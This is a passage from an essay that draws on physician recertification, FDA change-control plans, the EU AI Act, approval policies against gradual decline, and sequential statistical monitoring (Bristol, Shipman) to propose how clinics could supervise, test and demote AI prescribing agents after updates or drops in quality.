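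Most of the measures assessed knowledge or adherence to guidelines, which favours recent graduates. The studies also compared doctors of different ages more often than they followed the same doctors over time. A 60-year-old doctor may prescribe an outdated drug because she has forgotten what she learned, or because she remembers it but the recommended treatment has since changed.

*Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US* (2017), by Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues, found that 10.8 percent of patients died within 30 days when their hospital physician was under 40, compared with 12.1 percent when the physician was 60 or older. Among physicians who treated many patients, age made no difference. A companion study of surgeons found slightly lower mortality for patients of older surgeons. Both studies were observational, but they suggest that regular practice helps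 maintain some skills and that years since qualification are a crude guide to who needs checking.

Like the doctor with a good memory, an AI agent can fall behind. If a clinic freezes every part of its agent and a guideline then changes, the agent will keep following the old guideline. A certificate therefore needs an expiry date even if the configuration never changes.

### Does recertification improve care?

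ABIM's 1990 policy change let researchers compare doctors who were certified only a year or two apart but had different obligations. *Association Between Imposition of a Maintenance of Certification Requirement and Ambulatory Care–Sensitive Hospitalizations and Health Care Costs* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2014) compared patients of doctors certified in 1991, who had to recertify, with patients of doctors certified in 1989, who did not. The requirement made no measurable difference to hospital admissions that good outpatient care might have prevented, but costs grew about 2.5 percent less for patients whose doctors had to recertify. Some of the researchers worked for ABIM, which makes the finding on admissions more persuasive because it did not favour their employer.

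A smaller study by Hayes, Jackson and colleagues, also from 2014, compared 105 internists at four American veterans' hospitals. Doctors with lifetime certificates did as well as those with expiring ones on all ten measures of care. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit from expiring certificates.

Physicians have objected strongly to paying for a programme with such weak evidence behind it. *A Cost Analysis of the American Board of Internal Medicine's Maintenance-of-Certification Program* (Sandhu, Dudley and Kazi, 2015) estimated that the programme would cost internists an average of $23,607 each over ten years. Doctors' time made up about nine-tenths of the total cost. Critics also pointed out that ABIM earns fees from the requirements it sets, and that many questions had little to do with a specialist's daily work. In 2015, ABIM apologised and suspended the parts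 of the programme that asked doctors to assess their own practice.

The critics are right that nobody has shown a clear benefit to patients from repeating the check. A good examination can identify differences between doctors, as the study of new hospital physicians found. But a doctor who passed at 35 will probably pass at 45, so repeating the examination for everyone may cost a lot for each problem it finds. Repeating it could be more worthwhile for an AI agent, which may change far more in a month than a doctor does in ten years.

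### Returning after an absence

Doctors' skills and knowledge can decline while they are away for illness, parental leave or research. *Return to Practice Guidance* (2017), from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, treats three months away as the point at which this becomes more likely. The returning doctor and a senior colleague discuss what she did before, what has changed and which work worries her, then agree on a plan that may include supervised practice. In the United States, many state boards ask for evidence of competence after about two years without clinical work.

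Supervising doctors when they return to work is a better model for AI than the five-year cycle, because the check happens when there is reason to doubt their skills. The supervising colleague can also concentrate on the tasks most likely to have suffered. A returning anaesthetist might need someone beside her for emergency intubations but not for clinic appointments.

The doctor knows that she has been away, but a hospital may not know that its vendor has replaced a model, and it can't rely on the agent to report the change.

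### A plan for changes, approved in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a version with significant changes. If the device is software that learns from new data, the maker could have to apply after every round of retraining. The maker can instead describe its intended changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

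The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In it, FDA asks for the same three parts as in its 2024 version. The guidance also has a flowchart for deciding whether a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The maker first writes a description of modifications, which lists a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker must be able to test. It also states how often the changes will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same type, accepting images from another make of camera, or improving performance for a group of patients the device already covers. The device's intended use must stay the same.

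The modification protocol comes next and sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. The maker must keep test data separate from training data and set the passing score before seeing the results. FDA wants tests to compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If a change fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

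In the last part, the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.

FDA's 2024 guidance illustrates the process with hypothetical devices, including intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and other signals suggest that she is becoming unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software remains almost as good as the original at detecting real instability. The maker follows the protocol and the retrained model meets these conditions, so the maker can release it without a new application.

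In another scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and the maker wants to advertise this. Although the software appears to have improved, the maker must apply again because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A hospital might reasonably draw the same distinction for a prescribing agent. An agent that gets better at renewing drugs may also become able to adjust doses, but its record of renewals is not evidence that it should be adjusting them.

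A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In a third example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a listed group of patients, but has to judge the results by a standard other than the one in the protocol. That change also needs a new application.

Few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. For 72 percent of the plans, public information covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users. The researchers could not say what kept other makers from using the plans.

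Experience so far also comes from devices much simpler than an AI agent. In November 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not authorised any device that adapts by itself, according to Healthcare Dive. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds no sign that any of them uses generative AI, which includes language models.

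### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea to more than medical devices. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The provider must then show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements including those for accuracy, human oversight and risk management.

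Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains which changes qualify. The change has to come after the system is on the market and be one the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. It also has to affect whether the system meets the high-risk requirements or alter its intended purpose. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

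Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. For example, a provider could state that its software will adjust to each hospital's patients and that its accuracy will stay above a certain figure. If learning takes the system outside these limits, the exception no longer applies.

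None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744 of July 2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The European Commission's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

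The definition is unclear about some common changes. CERRE considers a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model in a high-risk system with a newer one, greatly affecting accuracy. Whether this change is substantial depends on what the provider anticipated in the first assessment. Providers therefore have an incentive to describe future changes broadly, and the outside assessor has to resist descriptions that would cover almost any update.

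Another of CERRE's examples involves four AI systems in a hospital. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a later one uses this estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate. But the alarm system was designed around the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Nobody has modified the alarm system, and the change to the first system is probably not substantial by itself. The hospital is the only organisation likely to see both systems.

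### An agent that changes every day

Both sets of rules allow frequent change. An American plan can cover automatic updates, even continuous ones, and the European exception was written for systems that learn in use. Both work best, though, when a maker can say in advance what will change. A company can promise to retrain on more X-rays from the same machines, but it can't list the lessons an agent will later write in its memory.

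The provider could instead limit what the agent may learn. A prescribing agent might store a patient's preferred pharmacy but not a general rule about when to renew a drug. The provider could test such preferences as a category, since the content of each entry matters little, and hold back new clinical rules until the next scheduled test. This would fit both sets of rules reasonably well, but the agent would learn fewer things that might make it more useful.

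A vendor's new model is harder to plan for because the provider knows that one will arrive but not how it will behave. A plan can therefore specify the tests but little about the change itself. FDA raised the problem in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that invites comments and sets no policy. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the paper suggests using a device's first assessment as a baseline. After a change to the model, instructions, safeguards or the way the device retrieves information, the maker would repeat the tests and compare the results.

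FDA is also considering a range of responses to a change, from documentation in the company's own records to authorisation before release, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). FDA asks how makers could detect updates to models they don't control. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) includes contracts and technical controls among the possible answers. A contract could require notice of updates and continued access to the old model during testing, which would help a hospital more than trying to infer an update from odd behaviour.

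The paper also asks whether FDA could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz notes that FDA has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that existing quality rules require new checks after a design change, but generative AI's performance may drift without any distinct change. According to Covington, formal policy may be months or years away.

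### How small declines add up

Repeating the tests after every update can still miss a slow decline if the tester compares each version only with the last, as Microsoft's Foundry tools do. Drug researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. When each trial is designed to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, a series of successful trials can end with a drug that is much worse than the first.

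Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how it could happen with medical software. Let m₁(f), m₂(f) and so on be the scores of version f on several measures, where higher is better. The regulator chooses a margin, ε, for each measure. A new version f′ is an acceptable update to f if

mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one.

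The new version may therefore be slightly worse on some measures, but it must be better on at least one. This rule is sensible for a single update, because requiring improvement on every measure would block many useful changes.

Suppose that a prescribing agent refers 90 percent of risky requests to a doctor and renews 90 percent of safe ones, and that the margin is five points on each measure. The first update lowers the referral rate by 2.5 points and raises the renewal rate by 1.25. The second lowers the renewal rate by 2.5 points and raises the referral rate by 1.25. The developers repeat this pattern, and the clinic compares each version with the one before.

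| After update | Risky requests referred | Safe requests renewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| 1 | 87.5 percent | 91.25 percent |
| 2 | 88.75 percent | 88.75 percent |
| 8 | 85 percent | 85 percent |
| 16 | 80 percent | 80 percent |

Every update meets the rule, yet after 16 updates the agent misses twice as many risky requests as it did at first. At Cursor's fastest release pace for Composer, 16 updates would take less than four days. Developers could cause this decline unintentionally by responding in turn to complaints about missed risks and complaints about unnecessary referrals, if they lose a little more with each change than they gain.

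Comparing each version with the original stops this decline at the second update, when the agent is worse than the original on both measures. But a fixed baseline becomes too easy to beat once the software has improved. Feng and colleagues simulated several approval policies for invented software that sorts cases into two groups. In one simulation, the proposed versions got steadily worse in small steps. In the other, they improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows how many of the cases that should be flagged were caught by the last approved version.

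| Approval policy | Steady small declines | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8 percent | 69.7 percent |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5 percent | 80.1 percent |
| Compare with the original | 77.9 percent | 74.9 percent |
| Compare with all earlier approved versions and limit errors | 77.8 percent | 79.9 percent |

In the second simulation, comparing updates with the original version allowed some that were much worse than the version in use, because they were still better than the weak original. The researchers therefore recommend that each update be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, so that the standard includes the best of them.

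They also limit the errors that build up over many tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of passing a bad update, the chance that at least one of 20 bad updates gets through is 64 percent. One of their policies divides a small allowance for errors among the tests in each period. With a period of 15 rounds and an allowance of 0.2, it keeps the expected number of bad approvals per period at or below 0.2. The stricter tests delay some good updates. When every proposed version was a large improvement, the software in use caught 75.3 percent of cases on average over the whole run under this policy, compared with 77.1 percent when the test used only the last version.

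FDA's guidance on change plans asks makers to compare each new version with both the original and the last version, which gives partial protection against decline. An agent that improves from referring 80 percent of risky requests to 95 percent could still lose that gain in small steps, since each version would beat the original and come close to the last. Comparing each new version with the best earlier one as well would reveal the decline with little extra effort, provided the clinic can still run that earlier version.

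These results assume that the patients stay much the same. When the simulated population changed so that different versions looked better at different times, the recommended policy approved bad updates. A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore develops policies for changing populations. The simulations covered software that makes predictions, but a prescribing agent can go wrong in more ways than two scores can capture, so a clinic would also have to measure the agent's dispositions, such as whether it reports its own mistakes.

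Feng and colleagues doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good changes quickly. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. British doctors have a similar arrangement, with yearly appraisals and a revalidation decision every five years. An agent that changes daily would need the full review much sooner.

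### Which changes should bring back closer supervision

An agent need not go back to full review after every edit, just as doctors returning from leave do not usually start their training again. CERRE offers a useful start by distinguishing changes to the model, the system around it (such as its tools and instructions), the safeguards, and the people who oversee it. The FDA's range of responses suggests that checks should get stricter as the possible harm increases.

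The table applies these ideas to the agent that renews blood-pressure prescriptions. As before, a clinician approves each renewal at level 2, is on call at level 3 and checks a sample afterwards at level 4. The table's assignments are a proposal that no one has tested in a clinic.

| Change | Supervision afterwards | Evidence needed to return to the earlier level |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of messages to patients | Same level | Repeat the standard tests, since wording can affect what patients report |
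| Facts about one patient in memory | Same level | Regular tests of this type of memory |
| General lessons in memory, or new instructions on when to renew | Level 2 where the old and new versions disagree, level 3 elsewhere | Reviewed disagreements and invented patients who need referral |
| A tool that only reads records | Level 3 | Logs showing that the agent reads the right record and uses it correctly |
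| A tool that can change records or send orders | Level 2 for every task that uses it | Reviewed cases with the tool, including failures |
| A looser safeguard, or a new drug or patient group | Level 2 for the cases newly allowed | Reviewed cases of that kind |
| Retrained weights or a new model from the vendor | Level 2 for all renewals | The full set of tests, then reviewed cases in each drug group |
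| Fewer or less experienced reviewers | Level 3 at most | Planted errors that measure how much the new reviewers catch |
| A change that the vendor can't identify | Level 2 for all renewals | The vendor identifies the configuration, and the agent then meets the conditions for that change |

An agent already at a stricter level than the table gives would stay at that level. The strictest rows are for a new model and for unknown changes, because the clinic then has no good reason to think that any earlier result still holds. This applies even to a new model that does better on every published test, since how readily an agent stops and refers a patient can change without affecting those scores. While the clinic checks for such a change, a clinician who approves each renewal can correct the agent.

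For smaller changes, the clinic can save time by running the old and new versions on the same requests, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. If they agree on 97 percent of 1,000 requests, a clinician can examine the 30 disagreements instead of all 1,000 requests. She should also check some of the agreements, because both versions may make the same mistake. The comparison won't reveal errors that depend on how patients reply to the new version's questions.

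Some changes should take effect before the clinic has finished testing them. If a drug turns out to be dangerous, the operator should block it that day. The main risk of a stricter safeguard is that the agent refers too many patients, and the clinic can monitor for that afterwards. Requiring every change to wait for full testing could leave patients exposed to a known fault in the meantime.

### What repeated review would cost

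Suppose a prescribing service handles 10,000 renewals a month, or about 330 a day. If the agent changed daily and every update restarted a review of 250 cases, a clinician would have to approve three-quarters of all renewals in advance. If each review instead required 250 cases in each of nine drug groups, as Doctronic's current rule may require, a clinician would have to approve every renewal in advance. The service would have little reason to use the agent, except perhaps to prepare renewals for clinicians.

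Skipping review could do patients more harm. If a bad update raised the rate of dangerous mistakes from one in 1,000 renewals to one in 100, patients would be exposed to 90 extra mistakes over 10,000 renewals. Reviewing the first 250 renewals would give a 92 percent chance of finding at least one dangerous mistake, if the reviewers recognise such mistakes. At three minutes per renewal, the review would take 12.5 hours.

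Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how often updates are bad. If one in 20 updates is bad, and the service withdraws each bad one it detects, the review takes about three hours of a clinician's time for every dangerous mistake it prevents. If one in 1,000 is bad, it takes about 150 hours, and the clinician could probably do more good elsewhere. Even a good update would show at least one dangerous mistake in 22 percent of such reviews, so a single mistake should lead to more checking before the service decides whether to withdraw the update.

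Nobody has published how often updates make clinical agents dangerous. Services could find out by recording the configuration and result of every review, and then review low-risk changes less. At first, they have to review more than may prove necessary. American boards took the opposite course with doctors, imposing a costly requirement on whole specialties before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients.

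Automated tests can screen out many bad updates before a clinician sees them, but they also need enough cases. If the old version refers 90 percent of risky cases, a service would need about 450 such cases per version to show that the new version's rate is no more than five percentage points lower. This assumes that the two versions are equally good and that the service wants an 80 percent chance of success. A one-point margin would require about 11,000 cases per version. Testing both versions on the same cases would reduce these numbers. The service also needs fresh cases from time to time, because developers who see the same test repeatedly may improve the agent only on that test.

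Clinics that use exactly the same configuration could share this work. Twenty clinics could each review a few dozen renewals and pool the results, as long as each also checked the agent with its own patients and records. If each clinic's agent kept its own general lessons in memory, the configurations would soon differ and pooling reviews would be harder.

The operator could also save up its changes and release them once a month. Reviewers would then examine one version instead of 30, and have enough time to reach a decision before the next one. If the monthly version does worse, though, it is harder to tell which change caused it, so the operator should still test each change separately before combining them.

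## Detecting decline and withdrawing permission

Tests after a planned update catch only the decline that testers are looking for. An agent may also get worse because its patients have changed or because a vendor has replaced the model without telling anyone, and the first sign may be a growing number of bad decisions. Doctors can decline without warning too, and medicine's responses range from closer supervision, which a supervisor can start within minutes, to loss of the licence, which can take years.

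### How hospitals respond to a concern

A supervisor who begins to doubt a resident can resume direct supervision the same day without a hearing, because she is still responsible for the patient. If the problem continues, the programme can arrange remediation, which means extra teaching and observed practice aimed at a particular weakness, followed by a new assessment. Remediation depends on somebody recording the problem, which supervisors often avoid doing.

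A qualified doctor usually has no supervisor nearby, so someone has to notice problems from a distance. The Canadian province of Alberta used multi-source feedback to pick out doctors whose practices needed a visit. *Family physician practice visits arising from the Alberta Physician Achievement Review* examined the reports on 51 of these doctors. The visitors found problems with medical records in 90 percent of cases, treatment in 86 percent and patient assessment in 76 percent. Such feedback can therefore point to weak clinical work as well as poor manners. But the study covered only flagged doctors, so it can't show how many problems the visitors would have found in an ordinary practice.

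American hospitals have two formal methods of evaluating doctors, which Vargas (2026) explains for medical staff in *Joint Commission Update 2026*. In an ongoing professional practice evaluation, the hospital regularly collects data on each doctor's work and uses the data when it renews her privileges. In a focused professional practice evaluation, the hospital examines more closely, for a limited time, how she performs a particular kind of work. Every doctor with a new privilege goes through a focused evaluation, whatever her certificates, experience or reputation. The hospital can also start one when somebody questions whether a doctor is still safe.

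The focused evaluation would suit an AI agent that is new to a clinic but has excellent results from elsewhere. The Joint Commission lets a hospital use another hospital's data about a doctor who does little work locally, but only to supplement its own data. A clinic could likewise use a vendor's results from other clinics only as a supplement to its own.

Hospitals often carry out the ongoing evaluation badly. Three of the four most common findings about medical staff in the Joint Commission's 2025 inspections were failures in this evaluation. Some hospitals had no data when they renewed a doctor's privileges, and others relied on a department chief's impression. Many used the same general measures for everyone, such as how promptly doctors completed their records, which would not reveal that a radiologist had begun to miss tumours.

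*Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes a hospital that combines general measures, including complaints from patients and families, with measures that the head of each clinical area chooses for the specialty. Measuring a prescribing agent's response time or the share of requests it completes would be like measuring how promptly a doctor finishes paperwork. The agent could score very well on both while renewing drugs that are unsafe for patients with failing kidneys.

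Closer scrutiny can also change how doctors work. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* reports a survey of about 120 physicians. Of those surveyed, 57 percent said that focused evaluation led doctors to avoid complex cases, and only 4 percent saw any benefit to care. Some described the process as a way for department heads to punish enemies. The angry written comments suggest that people with a grievance were more likely to answer, so the percentages may not be typical. Still, a doctor under investigation has an obvious reason to avoid patients who might do badly, and her results would then improve even if her skill did not.

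### Suspension and the right to a hearing

A hospital that restricts a surgeon's privileges may end her career, and she may sue the colleagues who recommended it. A 1986 federal law protects those colleagues from damages if they act fairly. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards for professional review actions*, they must make a reasonable effort to establish the facts and reasonably believe that the action will improve care. The hospital must tell the surgeon what it proposes and why, and the Code gives her at least 30 days to request a hearing. According to the law firm Poyner Spruill, she can call and cross-examine witnesses at the hearing, and the panel must give its reasons in writing.

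The hospital can suspend her in the meantime. The U.S. Code allows it to do so without these procedures for up to 14 days during an investigation. In an emergency, the hospital can suspend her immediately and hold the hearing later. Horty Springer (2012), another law firm, points out that the 14-day rule does not require a hospital to hold the hearing within 14 days.

A hospital that restricts a doctor for more than 30 days because of poor care or misconduct must report the restriction to the National Practitioner Data Bank, according to the NPDB. Other hospitals consult the data bank before they appoint a doctor. A hospital can spare a doctor's reputation, and perhaps avoid a lawsuit, by suspending her for 29 days. Consumer Watchdog reports that a data bank official conceded that this happens.

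By the end of 2007, almost half of American hospitals had never reported a restriction, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. In 2023 the figure was still about 45 percent, according to federal data cited by Coronis Health (2023), a billing company. Some of these hospitals may be small and have had nothing to report, but it would be surprising if so many had gone 33 years without a serious problem. When the federal government set up the data bank, it expected 5,000 reports a year.

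### Why licensing boards act late

Only a licensing board can stop a doctor from practising across the state, because a hospital's decision applies only in its own building. The Medical Board of California's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) shows that few complaints end with the board stopping a doctor from practising. About 155,000 doctors held active licences from the board that year.

| Stage | Number in the year | Average time |
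|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 | 155 days to process |
| Investigations opened | 1,013 | 330 days, or 542 when sworn officers investigated |
| Formal accusations | 239 | 94 days from referral to filing |
| Final outcomes | 38 licences revoked, 88 surrendered, 128 doctors put on probation | 400 days from filing |

A case that went to the sworn officers and took the average time at every stage would last just over three years. The board can suspend a doctor while her case continues, but it obtained only 30 interim suspension orders that year.

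Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, counted actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations and suspensions. American boards took an average of 0.81 such actions a year for every 1,000 doctors. At that rate, at most about 2.4 percent of doctors would face serious action during a 30-year career. *Importance of neuropsychological screening in physicians referred for performance concerns* cites estimates that 6 to 12 percent of doctors fall below acceptable standards. The gap suggests that boards deal with only part of the problem, though it does not measure how many cases they miss, because many of the doctors who fall below standard may need training rather than discipline.

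Ohio's board acted almost 11 times as often as the board in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook reasonably doubt that Ohio's doctors are 11 times worse. But their figures come from the data bank, which may be incomplete. They found no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, while the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations and 17 suspensions for that year. The state's count may include actions against other professionals the board licenses, which could explain part of the difference.

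Boards act late partly because they wait for complaints. About two-thirds of the complaints to California's board come from the public, and patients can recognise rudeness more easily than a poor choice of operation. Hospitals know more about the quality of a doctor's work, but they sent the board only 127 reports of discipline in the year. Complaints can also overwhelm a board's staff. The number of investigations the North Carolina Medical Board begins each year has risen by more than 70 percent since 2020, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

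The board must also prove its case against a doctor who may lose her livelihood, and it has good reason to be careful, because a mistaken revocation harms her and her patients. An AI agent has no livelihood to lose, so a clinic can return it to full review on suspicion alone. The vendor may object if its contract guarantees a certain amount of work, but the clinic can settle that before it starts using the agent.

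Fairness is only part of the explanation. A single bad outcome is weak evidence of a doctor's skill, because some patients die even with excellent care. It takes many cases to distinguish a worse doctor from an unlucky one, and the same is true of an AI agent.

### Adding up the evidence

A hospital that tested the death rate among a surgeon's patients every month, and investigated whenever it looked unusually high, would eventually investigate a good surgeon who had a bad month by chance. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how engineers in the Second World War solved this problem in armaments factories by checking production continuously and setting the alarm threshold to allow for repeated testing.

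One such method, the sequential probability ratio test, keeps a running score that compares two explanations, for example that a surgeon's results are normal or that her patients' odds of dying have doubled. After each operation, the score rises if the outcome was more likely under doubled odds than under normal odds, and falls if it was less likely. Each change equals the logarithm of the outcome's probability under doubled odds divided by its probability under normal odds.

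Surgeons who take the sickest patients would soon set off the alarm if every death counted equally. A risk-adjusted test therefore scores each outcome according to the patient's predicted risk of death, p. In a test designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death adds ln(2/(1 + p)) to the score and a survival subtracts ln(1 + p). For a patient with a 2 percent risk, a death adds 0.67 and a survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a 30 percent risk, a death adds only 0.43 and a survival subtracts 0.26. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (2000) applied a closely related method to heart surgery data in which 6.6 percent of patients had died within 30 days.

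The hospital sets the alarm line by choosing two probabilities. The false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that a surgeon with normal results sets off the alarm. The power, 1 − β, is the chance that the test detects a surgeon whose patients' odds of dying have doubled. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α). If the score falls to a lower line, ln(β/(1 − α)), the hospital stops the test and concludes that the results are normal. A lower false-alarm rate raises the alarm line, so fewer good surgeons face an investigation, but a bad one operates for longer before the alarm sounds.

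### Bristol and Harold Shipman

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) applies this method to two British scandals. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered his patients. The researchers wanted to know when a hospital or health authority using the test could have noticed the excess deaths.

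For Bristol, the researchers used the deaths of children under one year old who had heart surgery there between 1984 and 1995. With reasonable alarm thresholds, the test could have raised an alarm after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published, about four years before the end of that period. The hospital needed a comparison with other hospitals because its own death rate could not show whether they did better. The researchers also tested a team of adult heart surgeons in London, whose results did not differ significantly from the expected results.

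For Shipman, the alarm could have sounded in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and which doctors the researchers compared him with. An alarm in 1985 would have come 13 years before police arrested him in 1998, and at least 150 of his victims died after that earlier date. An alarm in 1997 would have come only about a year before the arrest. Spiegelhalter and Best describe the 1985 alarm as only theoretically possible, because nobody had data on the death rates of individual family doctors' patients.

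Both tests also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers knew where to look. A real monitoring system would have had to pick Shipman out of about 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate for each doctor, around 1,350 innocent doctors could have set off the alarm.

Aylin, Best and colleagues (2003), in *Following Shipman*, tried a more realistic version on data from 1993 to 1999 for 1,009 family doctors. They adjusted the alarm line for the number of doctors and for unrecorded differences between patients. With one setting, 33 doctors crossed the line, including Shipman. With a setting designed to detect larger increases, Shipman and 11 others crossed it (Thomas, 2003, *Could maths have caught Shipman?*). Many of the deaths in the other 11 practices had occurred in care homes, which probably explained the high rates. The researchers wanted an alarm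 to lead to a careful investigation before anyone accused the doctor.

The method has done reasonably well in hospitals. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* tested it on 23,020 heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power. Over 83 hospital-years, the method gave six alerts at three hospitals, compared with five at two hospitals in the state's reports. This suggests software can find roughly the same problems as the state's analysts, although with so few alerts, a small difference in accuracy would be hard to detect.

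### When an agent's errors triple

Suppose a clinic's agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and makes a mistake in 1 percent of them. One day its error rate rises to 3 percent, perhaps because the vendor has replaced the model. The clinic uses a sequential test to distinguish these two rates, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 90 percent power.

The calculation takes four steps:

1. A mistake is three times as likely at the higher error rate, so each one adds ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10 to the score.
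2. A correct renewal is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so each one changes the score by ln(0.97/0.99) = −0.0204.
3. The alarm line is ln(0.90/0.05) = ln 18 = 2.89.
4. At an error rate of 3 percent, the score rises by an average of 0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132 per reviewed renewal. It therefore takes about 2.89/0.0132, or 220, reviewed renewals to reach the alarm line.

How long that takes depends almost entirely on how many renewals the clinic reviews.

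| Share reviewed | Time until the alarm | Renewals handled by then | Mistakes by then | Mistakes above the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 4.4 months | 4,400 | 132 | 88 |
| 20 percent | 1.1 months | 1,100 | 33 | 22 |
| 100 percent | About a week | 220 | 7 | 4 |

Reviewers checking a 5 percent sample would see only about seven of the 132 mistakes made before the alarm. If they reviewed every renewal before it took effect, they could also stop the mistakes they noticed. But at three minutes per renewal, full review takes 50 hours a month, compared with two and a half for the sample.

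The clinic can get most of the benefit of both by adding an earlier warning line. If it accepts a 20 percent chance of a false warning, the line sits at ln(0.90/0.20) = 1.50, and the score reaches it after about 115 reviewed renewals. Once the score reaches it, the clinic reviews every renewal until the score crosses the main alarm line or falls back. This cuts the average delay from 4.4 months to about 2.4, and the number of mistakes from 132 to about 72. A false warning leads only to a few days of extra review. A hospital would struggle to treat a surgeon this way, because colleagues and patients would notice that she was under suspicion.

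A clinic that monitors its agent indefinitely also has to stop the score from falling below zero. Otherwise, after 1,000 reviewed renewals at the normal error rate, the score would be around −9, and the agent could make many mistakes before it returned to zero. With a floor at zero, three mistakes within any 22 consecutive reviewed renewals are enough to set off the alarm. But the floor also means that an agent that never gets worse will set off the alarm about once every 2,400 reviewed renewals on average. If the clinic reviews every renewal, that is a false alarm every two or three months, so it may want to raise the alarm threshold.

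This assumes that reviewers notice the mistakes. If they notice only half, an increase from 1 to 3 percent looks to them like an increase from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. With the original settings, the score then tends to fall even though the agent's error rate has tripled. The clinic can plant errors to measure what share its reviewers catch, then adjust the test to the rates they will see. The adjusted test would need about 440 reviewed renewals instead of 220.

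The rarest mistakes are the hardest to monitor. If dangerous mistakes rose from one in 1,000 renewals to three in 1,000, the test would need about 2,200 reviewed renewals to detect the change. Collecting that many would take more than two months if every renewal were reviewed, or almost four years if only 5 percent were. Invented patients who all need referral can reveal some problems much sooner. If the agent normally fails to refer 10 percent of them and the figure rises to 30 percent, about 19 such patients are enough on average to detect the change, as long as the agent treats them like real ones.

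### Automatic demotion in the Digital Apprentice

*The Digital Apprentice*, by Weber and Taneja (2026) of the company Pheo, is one of the few proposals for AI agents that specify exactly when an agent should gain or lose permission. Its system sets permission separately for each of an agent's skills. At first the agent only observes a professional at work. It then writes practice drafts, all of which a person checks, and later drafts that take effect once a person approves them. At the highest level, the agent works alone and the person intervenes only in exceptional cases.

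Decisions about promotion depend mainly on the correction rate. For a window W of consecutive outputs, the rate is

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x),

where c(x) is 1 if output x needed a human correction and 0 if it did not. After the initial observation period, which ends when a person authorises it, the agent moves up a level only if:

- its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is also below a fixed limit;
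- enough of its outputs reach a minimum quality score, if the operator has a validated way to score them;
- a person authorises the promotion.

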